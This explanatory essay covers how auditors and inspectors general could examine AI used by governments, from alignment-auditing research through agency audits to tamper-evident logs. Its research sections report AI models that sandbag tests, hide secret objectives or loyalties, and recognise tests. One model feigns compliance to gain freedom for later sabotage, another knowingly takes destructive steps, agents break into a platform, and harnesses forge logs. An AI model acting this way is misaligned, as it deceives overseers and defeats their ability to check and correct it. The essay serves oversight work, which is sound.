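One failure is weak evidence, since that team might have been unlucky. People can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had one repeat the investigation many times. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. Its success depended on tools for searching the training data and reading the model's internals.

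Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model and trained it more thoroughly not to reveal its secret objective. Simple black-box methods then failed, even when the questioner already knew the objective. But one pattern of activity appeared inside the model when it exploited a quirk. The researchers did not ask a team of auditors to investigate the rebuilt model, so they were unsure whether finding this pattern would have helped a team uncover the objective.

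A larger study complicates the case for white-box access, because tools for looking inside models did worse than the best black-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours and gave an AI investigator various tools. The investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% of the time with the best tool, a black-box tool that automatically generated a wide range of prompts. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was about 22%.

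The investigator sometimes failed even when it had useful evidence. One tool pointed clearly to programming competitions, where the model under investigation was cheating, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might have followed the clue. The tools that Sheshadri and colleagues compared also did not include a search of the training data, which had helped so much in the earlier game.

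Auditors can also accuse the wrong model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. This behavior is called sandbagging, and a model might use it to hide a dangerous ability. A second team spent 160 working hours on the models and classified only one of the five correctly. It accused all three honest models and cleared one of the sandbaggers, which the team's report called "the only model that should be deployed" (quoted in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*).

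The first team had given the models harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives, to mislead the auditors. When the auditors could also train the models, they got two out of five right. Showing a sandbagging model a single correct answer restored its full performance, but this sometimes improved honest models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore found it easier to remove sandbagging than to prove it. An IG who wrongly and publicly accused an agency of running a corrupted model would find it hard to be believed the next time.

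The auditors did much better against Anthropic's saboteurs. A researcher working with an AI auditor correctly classified three saboteurs and two harmless models within two hours. The AI auditor's own summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The researcher found the evidence against the other two by reading the most suspicious of the AI auditor's thousands of transcripts. However, Treutlein and colleagues had not trained these models to hide what they were doing, and someone corrupting a government system presumably would.

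### Hidden loyalty

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve a particular person or group. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, treats this as a separate danger from AI systems that openly serve a head of government. Legislators and judges can see open loyalty and object to it. A model with a hidden loyalty could pass through procurement and end up in many agencies at once, including the armed forces. The paper also warns that such a model could pass on its loyalty if its developer used it to help build the next one.

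Comparing the benefits agency's outcomes between towns can expose the rule against one of them. But a model loyal to the minister would not need a fixed rule. It might approve a donor's doubtful claim one week and leave an awkward figure out of a report to parliament the next, and the refusals would show no pattern.

Secret loyalties in AI models are still hard to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits caught almost nothing unless the auditor already knew whom the model served. Checking the training data worked better. An IG could reasonably start by testing for loyalty to the obvious candidates, such as the minister, the president and the supplier's chief executive, but she would be less likely to think of a foreign government or a middle-ranking engineer.

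These experiments show that hidden loyalties are hard to find, but they are not evidence that any government has bought a model with one. A minister who controls an agency would usually find it easier to write an improper instruction and delete it afterwards. A hidden loyalty is more useful to someone who cannot write the agency's instructions, or who expects an auditor to read them.

### Models that recognise a test

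Auditors need to be even more careful not to overstate what a test shows when they are looking for deliberate misconduct. In one of the sabotage transcripts, a supposed employee pressed a model to release another AI system without permission. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether the request was a test and noted that refusing would make it look compliant and might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, and anyone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

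Developers report test recognition in their system cards, the documents in which they publish a model's test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Mythos 5 recognises tests and reasons about being graded at significant rates, and that it does not always put this into words. Unspoken recognition is hard to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months earlier, covered the same problem. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, that model remarked on being tested about 30% more often than an older one, but Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

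Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an AI auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real use. A score for how realistic its tests looked rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested models cheated about as often as before, perhaps because recognising the tests had little effect on their behaviour, or because the tests were still too easy to spot. A government auditor could make her tests more realistic in the same way, because her agency should already have these materials and she can get them without asking the supplier.

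### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is often the most informative record an auditor can get. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an experiment in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions.

But the written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer, as in the loan decisions that depended on religion without mentioning it. In a related example from the June card, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive steps to finish a user's task, and Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised these steps as transgressions while taking them. Someone with only black-box access could not have found that evidence. Developers can also make the problem worse by penalising suspicious reasoning in training,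 since a model may then learn to disguise the reasoning and keep the behaviour.

An IG should give a model's incriminating reasoning more weight than its innocent reasoning. If the model writes that it is refusing a claim because of the applicant's town, she has an excellent lead and can test it by changing the address and running the claim again. She learns very little if the model instead writes a sensible paragraph about proof of income.

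### What a supplier will show a government auditor

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments of leading AI companies use public information and products anyone can buy. Deeper access usually depends on a private contract, and the company can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

The research organisation METR got unusually good access after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR (2026) could quote the agents' reasoning and took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. But its investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to fix the problem. An IG who faced such restrictions at an agency would have to report a scope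 limitation.

Today an IG could realistically expect black-box access through the agency's own account, along with the agency's instructions to the model, the contract and any logs the agency kept. The supplier's system card is public. She would probably not get the model's settings, the training data or a retired version. A US IG can subpoena a contractor's documents, but the company may resist by claiming trade secrecy, and a subpoena for documents probably could not make it run experiments for her. If the agency runs an open-weight model, one whose settings the developer has published, on its own computers, she has white-box access without asking anybody, though she usually still can't see the original training data.

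Suppliers have good reason to keep some things secret, because a thief who copied a powerful model could misuse it. They also have an interest in being hard to audit. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The results from *AuditBench* slightly support Google's claim, but the experiments with training data are evidence against it.

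A company can protect its model during an audit by letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the model, or by bringing them to a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, more than 300 people from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities in person. Financial auditors also have strict duties of confidentiality.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems. For the benefits agency, a useful contract would oblige the supplier to:

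- let the IG test the exact version in use, through the same channel as real claims;
- report every change to the model, since an audit of last month's version may no longer apply;
- allow supervised analysis of the model's internals;
- hand over all data from any extra training done for the agency, which is a much smaller request than the supplier's whole training set and more likely to contain a rule about one town;
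- make the relevant engineers available for interview;
- accept that the IG decides what to publish, apart from genuine secrets.

A contract alone would not be enough, because the agency signs it, and a department head who disliked an audit could waive these terms or not enforce them. The IG's right of access would therefore have to be in a statute that applies directly to the supplier. A large government could probably insist on this, but a small country that depends on one foreign company might have to accept the terms it is offered.

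Even with full legal rights, auditors would face a technical limit. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company they are examining, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

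## What auditors have found in government AI so far

The automated systems that have done the most damage in government were much simpler than a language model. Anyone who read the rules behind Australia's Robodebt scheme could have understood them, but the ombudsman who examined the scheme in its first year missed the main problem. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the ombudsman identified the injustice, but the government did not act on his main recommendation.

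### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, which Australia began testing in 2015 and expanded the next year. The tax office had figures for people's annual earnings, but their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The system often divided the annual figure by 26, as if people had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The system averaged the year's earnings to $500 a fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits, and so calculated a debt. The student had to disprove it, perhaps with payslips several years old. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

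The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the federal government, reported on the scheme in April 2017. The Ombudsman criticised unclear letters and poor support for people who received them, but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had at the time. The report did not settle whether averaging was lawful. Ministers later cited it to defend the scheme.

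A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, explained in 2023 how this had happened. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. The commission found that two departments had tried to mislead and impede the ombudsman. Officials also proposed wording for his report, and one told colleagues they could in effect co-write it.

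The ombudsman's office could still have pressed the legal question harder. A month before its report appeared, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, had ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions of that kind, so few people knew about the ruling. The government did not concede this until November 2019, in a court case brought by Deanna Amato, who had received one of the debts.

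The commission recommended that officials be legally required to help the ombudsman. It also wanted the ombudsman to log contacts with a department under investigation, which would make it easier to see who had influenced a report.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often demanding back a whole year's childcare benefit over a small mistake. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications officials should check. For part of that time the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

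Parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, were fighting the authority by 2014. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, reported on more than 200 families who had lost their benefits, and recommended compensation, which they did not get for years. Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, had reached a similar conclusion that March, but her managers set her memo aside and the public learned of it only in 2020.

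Two members of parliament and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept public attention on the matter. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority reported on the model's use of nationality, which the tax authority had removed nearly two years earlier. A parliamentary inquiry followed in December, and the government resigned the next month.

The ombudsman therefore acted about three years after the parents' lawyer, and the watchdog that examined the model acted another three years later. But an earlier audit of the model would have revealed only part of the problem. The model selected people for checks, while officials, a harsh reading of the law, and courts that long upheld that reading turned small errors into ruinous debts.

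### Guides for auditing AI

Audit offices were already writing methods for this work. GAO published an AI accountability framework in June 2021, drawing on experts from government, industry and nonprofit groups (Martin, 2021, *GAO Develops Framework to Guide AI Accountability*). Its four parts cover governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each lists practices an agency should follow, questions an auditor can ask and evidence to request. For example, an auditor reviewing data asks where the training data came from and whether it represents the people the system will affect.

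GAO later applied 11 of these practices to a Department of Homeland Security system that detects personal information in reports of cyber threats. According to OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity*, the department had fully followed four and partly followed five. It had not documented where the data came from or assessed whether the data was reliable. GAO made eight recommendations.

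The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a more technical guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020 and have since updated it. It covers a system from the decision to build it through its use on real cases, including its management, fairness and model quality. Auditors following the guide may need to read code or reproduce parts of a model's results, so audit offices need staff with those skills.

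The Netherlands Court of Audit applied a similar framework of its own in 2022 to nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using. It checked governance, the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics. Three met all the basic requirements. The six that did not included a police system that predicted where crimes such as burglary were likely. The police had not checked it for bias.

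This audit was much more specific than a review of general policy, because each finding concerned a named system that somebody could fix. But many of the requirements only cover whether an organisation has a safeguard, such as a bias check. An auditor who finds that the police never ran the check still does not know whether their predictions were biased.

### Which uses count as high-impact

An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives American auditors a federal rule to audit against. It requires agencies to identify "high-impact" uses of AI, those that serve as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, health or safety. Agencies must test these uses before launch, assess their impact, keep monitoring them, maintain human oversight and provide a way to appeal, among other safeguards. But each agency classifies its own systems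 and can avoid this extra work by deciding that a system is not high-impact. In 2026 two inspectors general (IGs) disputed decisions of this kind.

*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, examines two general-purpose chatbots that the department's staff are allowed to use with patient information. Inspectors read policies, messages and minutes and interviewed the department's leaders. The department could not measure how much clinicians used the chatbots, so the inspectors looked at an app where staff shared prompts (instructions for a chatbot). Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for clinical notes.

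The department was already testing another AI tool, which listens to appointments and drafts notes, and had classed it as high-impact. It had not given the chatbots that classification, although staff were using them for similar work. Its AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors considered this a poor analogy, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chatbot writes new text that may end up in a patient's record.

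The inspectors did not measure how often the chatbots were wrong, but they cited an outside study that found a 1.5% rate of invented content in AI-written clinical notes. In that study, 44% of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. The inspectors also searched the patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 staff reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the chatbots are safe, because the reporting form has no category for AI and nothing in a medical record shows that a chatbot wrote part of it.

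The OIG recommended that the department define which clinical uses it permits, consider giving the chatbots the same safeguards as the note-taking tool, and add AI to its patient safety monitoring. The department agreed "in principle" with the first recommendation and agreed with the other two. It set a target of April 2027, ten months after the report, for all three.

Some changes came sooner because VA OIG had already published a warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in January. The department's AI leaders then gave its patient safety centre a place on an AI committee, and the centre planned to add AI to the reporting form. The warning seems to have had some effect, although Cheryl Mason, the department's IG, has said that early alerts have little impact.

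The second dispute concerned the Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms. It published its first list of AI uses in March 2026, after publishing none from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. The list had seven uses, all at an early stage. GAO recommended procedures for meeting the reporting rules.

In September the SBA's OIG found a use that was not on the list, a pilot program for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency had signed a $300,000 contract for the pilot in January with Palantir, a data analysis company. The OIG believed the program was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though it could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent.

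The OIG also found that the agency had no finished AI strategy or policy on generative AI, and that its AI governance board had never met. It made six recommendations, including a complete inventory and a better way to identify high-impact uses. The agency agreed to all six. The OIG will close them once it sees evidence that the agency has acted.

### Missing records at the tax agency

At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the main problem was missing records. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who audits the IRS, reviewed how the agency checked the data behind its high-impact AI. Staff said in interviews that they did check it, but only one of five uses had documents describing the tests, according to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Managers acknowledged that better documentation would help but had not made it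 a priority.

The inspector general recommended that the IRS adopt a standard procedure for checking data and keep a record of each check. The IRS agreed and said it had already made the change. It also promised to finish impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was already using, which means it had put some of them into use before assessing them.

The same watchdog had reported in June on the chatbots the IRS uses in collecting tax debts. Glover (2026) reported in *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* that the IRS needed a process to gauge the chatbots' accuracy. Bramwell (2026) reported in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that its data on their performance was too unreliable to show whether they worked well.

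GAO found gaps in the IRS's inventory too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, counted 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were exempt from public reporting because they were sensitive or still in research. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. The inventory also left out several AI tools that officials said they had contracted for to help build criminal cases, so an auditor who used it to choose systems to test would have missed them. Executive Gov reported that the IRS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations.

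Incomplete inventories are an old problem. In 2023 GAO reviewed lists of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI across the government and made 35 recommendations. Like the housing office's contract files, these lists matter because investigators can't ask for something unless they know it exists.

### The Pentagon's oversight office

GAO examined the staff meant to oversee AI at the Department of Defense. The department's approach to safe and trustworthy AI, which it calls "Responsible AI", is led by its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Department officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office responsible for the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised jobs.

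A Pentagon council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete. Meanwhile, the department was trying to adopt AI faster. Its January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" force and for models free from usage rules that might limit lawful military applications, according to GAO's October report, *Artificial Intelligence*.

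GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four of the ten had not identified operational risks. The Air Force complained that suppliers' models came with too little information about their data and algorithms, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The ten chosen cases can't represent all 378, and the respondents were describing their own work.

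GAO recommended that the department establish a charter for the council and address the office's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email. But officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, so the office may not get more staff soon. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

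### Wrong formulas in the Dutch probation service

In February 2026, Dutch justice ministry inspectors reported on how the algorithms worked that the probation service Reclassering Nederland used to estimate whether someone would reoffend. The service used them in about 44,000 cases a year, and judges relied on its reports when deciding sentences and early release.

The Dutch probation service's system for assessing risk was wrong 20% of the time, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). One algorithm, Oxrec, had separate formulas for convicted people and suspects, and the service had used each for the wrong group since 2018. The algorithm also mishandled drug use, left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. In most cases the errors made the risk look lower than it was.

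The service stopped using the algorithms. Its director, Jessica Westerik, could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the errors, though she thought it very unlikely. Researchers had warned the ministry in 2020 that Oxrec's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling, but the swapped formulas, a separate problem, remained in use for years after that.

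A governance audit can miss an error like a swapped formula. The probation service could have had an ethics board, a complete inventory and a signed impact assessment and still have run the wrong calculation. To find the mistake, someone had to compare the calculation in use with the one its designers intended.

### Paperwork, behaviour and political abuse

Most of the 2026 audits examined management and records rather than what a system did:

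| Auditor and subject | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Tax inspector general on high-impact IRS systems | Interviews and test documents |
| Tax inspector general on IRS chatbots | The agency's performance data |
| GAO on the IRS | Inventory, skills and management |
| VA OIG on clinical chatbots | Documents, interviews and shared prompts |
| SBA OIG on the agency's AI | Strategy, policies and inventory |
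| GAO on SBA's reporting | Published AI inventories |
| GAO on the Pentagon | Guidance, staffing and a survey |
| Dutch justice inspectors on probation | The algorithms' formulas, data and errors |

Only the Dutch inspectors clearly examined how a system reached its results. The published findings from the seven American audits include no error rate that the auditors measured by testing a system themselves. Another report by the tax inspector general came closer. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, it found that the models the IRS used to choose tax returns for examination had led to many examinations that changed nothing. That is evidence about the models' results, although an examination that finds no error may still have been reasonable to open.

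This is partly because auditors need a standard to audit against, and OMB's memorandum mostly requires procedures. Testing also depends on records and a working copy of the system, which the agency may not have kept. The Pentagon's inspector general set out to assess the AI office's products and purchasing as well as its policies, but limited the evaluation to strategy and policy after finding that the office still had work to do on both. In a review of AI purchasing, GAO found that four agencies were not collecting lessons, for example about contract terms on data rights. Those lessons might have made later systems easier to audit.

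Auditors sensibly check governance first when an agency can't list its systems or say who is responsible for them. But an agency could carry out nearly every recommendation in these American reports and still run a system like the hypothetical one that refuses benefits to self-employed people from one town.

None of the eight audits tried to establish whether a political leader had used AI against opponents or to favour friends. Some covered tools that could do a lot of harm if someone chose their targets for political reasons, such as those that flag loans as fraudulent or help to build criminal cases. The auditors found that agencies had left such tools off their lists, but this is not evidence that anyone misused them.

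The Robodebt commission did examine political leaders. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who first took the scheme to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. It also found that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Both men rejected the findings. The commission could compel ministers to testify in public. The Labor Party, which had been in opposition throughout the scheme, set up the commission three months after winning the 2022 election.

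## Logs that an agency cannot quietly change

When an AI agent does a clerk's work, its log may be the only evidence of who ordered what, and the agency under investigation usually keeps that log. Auditors found that IRS staff had not documented most of their data checks. An official with something to hide could go further and rewrite or delete a log. Computer scientists have known for decades how to make rewriting detectable, but it is harder to ensure that a log was accurate and complete in the first place.

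### What to record

Suppose an AI agent has replaced the clerk in the invented housing case. A useful log of its work would contain:

| Item | Entry in the housing case |
|---|---|
| Instruction, and who gave it | "Split the inspections into four contracts"; the regional director, signed in as herself |
| Model version | The exact version and settings in use that day |
| Inputs | Damage survey, budget, bidding rules, list of suppliers |
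| Tools used | Supplier database, purchasing system |
| Output | Four contracts of $225,000, all to her brother's firm |
| Human approval | The regional director, for all four |
| Time | When each step happened |

Solozobov (2026) proposes a similar record in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* and points out that a log can hold enough information to replay a decision but not enough to judge it. An auditor who gave the agent the same instruction might get the same four contracts, but to see that they were improper, she would also need to know that the law required open bidding above $250,000.

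The log should also cover changes to the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a single time-stamped record of how a model is chosen, trained, approved and used. In the benefits agency, such a record might show that somebody added the rule against one town to the model's instructions on a particular day.

### Naming the person behind an instruction

Managers can search a junior official's account and question him if he misuses an AI agent, but if the suspect is the director, the people who would normally investigate work for her. She may also never instruct the agent from her own account. She could have an assistant type the instruction, use an account that several administrators share, or issue a general policy that the agent applies months later. The log would then record the agent's actions accurately but identify the wrong person as responsible.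 Because the agent did the work a clerk would have done, no clerk can testify against her, and she can blame the software unless the log connects her to the instruction.

AI agents complicate this by passing work to other agents, sometimes at other companies. Solozobov judges that a system of fixed rules could supply five of the six parts of his record almost automatically, while an agent could supply none without changes to his scheme. He based this on the designs and did not test it on working systems.

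Engineers are developing ways to identify agents and the people they act for. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Under the draft, a person signs in and approves what the agent may do, and a separate server records the approval and issues the permission as a "grant". Clicking "confirm" in the agent's chat window is not enough, because the agent's own software records that click. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the machine running the agent holds neither the keys nor the rules, so the agent cannot authorise itself.

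The draft standard's minimum log includes the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. In the housing office, an IG might learn that the director let the agent create contracts, but not for how much or with which firm. Zhao wants each approval to cover those details. Even then, the record would identify only an account, so investigators would still have to establish who was using it and what that person understood.

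### A chain of fingerprints

A tamper-evident log reveals later changes. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good formula, finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

Each entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The computer then calculates the new entry's own fingerprint from its text and the previous fingerprint together. Here are three entries from the housing office, with invented fingerprints of four characters (real ones often have 64):

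| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Director tells the agent to split the job | None | 4c1e |
| 2 | Agent creates four contracts | 4c1e | a97b |
| 3 | Director approves all four | a97b | 03d8 |

Suppose the director later gets a technician to change entry 1 so that it names the purchasing manager instead of her.

1. The new text gives entry 1 a new fingerprint, b25f. Entry 2 still contains 4c1e, so anyone who checks the chain will see that it breaks there.
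2. The technician replaces 4c1e with b25f in entry 2. This changes entry 2's own fingerprint, and the chain now breaks at entry 3.
3. He corrects entry 3 as well. The chain is consistent again, but it ends in e7a4 instead of 03d8.

A long chain doesn't stop a technician who can rewrite all of it, because a computer can recalculate a million entries in seconds. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges this weakness in its own design. Only someone who had kept a copy of the hash 03d8 could tell that the director's log was forged.

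### Who should hold the copies

The copy of the fingerprints has to be somewhere the director can't reach. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the agency if it runs the log and keeps the only copy. The paper's design keeps sensitive records private and deposits only their fingerprints outside the agency.

A standard fingerprint is 32 bytes, so an agency that sent its latest one to an outside body every hour would send less than 300 kilobytes a year, about the size of a small photograph. The outside body would learn nothing about individual cases.

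The agency's IG is an obvious recipient of the fingerprints, but probably shouldn't be the only one. The IGs whom the president dismissed in 2025 lost access to their departments' networks. If the agency also sent the fingerprints to GAO and a court, a forger would have to alter the copies in all three places.

Someone could still rewrite entries made since the last hourly fingerprint without being noticed. Fingerprints also cannot restore a deleted log. If the director wiped everything, the IG could prove that a log had existed and report a scope limitation, but she would not know what it had contained. To protect against deletion, the outside body would have to hold a full copy, perhaps encrypted, which is a much bigger responsibility than storing fingerprints.

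### Checking one record among a million

Suppose a benefits agency refuses a woman's claim, and she wants to know whether anyone has altered her file since. With a chain, an auditor might have to recalculate thousands of later entries, many about other people. A tree of fingerprints makes the check much quicker.

For example, a log might hold four records, A, B, C and D. The computer calculates a fingerprint for each. It combines the fingerprints of A and B into one, does the same for C and D, and then combines those two results into a single top fingerprint, which the outside body keeps. To check record C, the auditor needs only C itself, D's fingerprint and the combined fingerprint for A and B. She calculates C's fingerprint, combines it with D's, combines the result with the one for A and B, and checks whether the final result matches the top fingerprint.

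Checking one record in a log of four takes two extra fingerprints. A log of eight takes three, and each further doubling adds one, so checking one record among a million takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. The auditor doesn't need to see any of the other records.

*Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design in which a log of 80 million events needed only three kilobytes of proof. It also describes Certificate Transparency, which uses such trees to protect billions of the certificates that help web browsers recognise genuine sites. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the methods through several generations of research, so an agency that wanted a log like this would not have to wait for new technology.

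### False, missing and unlogged entries

A fingerprint shows that an entry has not changed, but the entry may have been false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with Aider, an AI coding agent. They added a fingerprint chain to its harness, the software that runs the model and writes the log, and then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

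Logs can also be incomplete by accident. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of another coding agent, SWE-agent. When the model asked for several tools at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar problem affected 19 of 28 runs in one set. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its design protects the entries it receives but does not guarantee that it receives all of them.

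Zhao proves that an auditor cannot detect a missing entry by reading the log more carefully. Suppose an agent sends two emails with permission and logs both. The log is the same whether or not the agent also sent a third email without permission and left it out, so an auditor who has only the log cannot know which happened.

An auditor needs two records written by different parties. Zhao gives an invented example in which a company claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The auditor compares the agent's log with records from the permission server and the mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through. She finds one email that nobody had properly authorised, which is enough to disprove the claim. To confirm it, she would have had to account for every email. She also finds an email that is missing from the agent's log, but a person might have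 sent it from the same account, so she cannot blame the agent without more evidence.

Dai and colleagues tested this idea by keeping their own ledger of what passed between harness and model. When they compared it with the logs, they caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 honest logs. In a separate test, human readers without a ledger recognised only 37% of altered logs, based on the majority verdict of three readers per log. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

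Zhao assumes that the audited team does not control the teams running the mail gateway and the permission server. In a government department, one minister may be in charge of all three, so the second writer may not be independent enough. For the housing contracts, a better second record would be a separate treasury's payments list, since the brother's firm gains nothing until it is paid.

None of these records would cover work done on another system. The director could ask a commercial chatbot on her own phone how to split the contract, much as the US defense secretary used Signal on his. The treasury would still have records of the payments, but the agency's log would not contain her question.

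### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules. Article 12, its main provision on logs, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Verma and colleagues count government welfare systems as high-risk. The article lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For a benefits system, the article gives only general purposes that the logs must serve, such as identifying risks.

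*Article 19* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires suppliers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, though data protection law or other rules can change it. Suppliers must also give authorities access to the logs on request, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*. None of these rules requires fingerprints or an outside copy of the logs.

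Under an amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026, these duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems in certain regulated products. Systems for public authorities that are in use before these dates have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

Six months is short compared with the time inquiries can take. The Pentagon inquiry into the defense secretary's messages took about nine months, and Australia's Royal Commission reported on Robodebt eight years after testing began. An agency that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum could lawfully have deleted the relevant ones before either inquiry finished.

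US federal law leaves more to each agency. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve adequate records of their decisions. In August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explained which AI materials count as records. Material that an agency relies on to make decisions may well be a record. But merely keeping an audit trail inside an AI system "does not establish that the audit trail is a federal record". It would become one if, for example, the agency captured it for an investigation.

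This is a serious weakness for oversight, because a log might gain protection only after somebody becomes suspicious. Until then, an agency that classes the log as a non-record can delete it without the Archives' approval. An agency can destroy even some official records quickly. It may destroy an "intermediary" record once it has created the next one, and it might argue that an agent's working steps are intermediary records once the refusal letter exists.

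The guidance is mainly about employees who use AI for research, summaries and drafts. It doesn't discuss AI agents that decide cases, though the Archives may issue more advice as uses change. An agency would find it hard to argue that a log it relied on for decisions was not a record, but each agency is responsible for making that judgement, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

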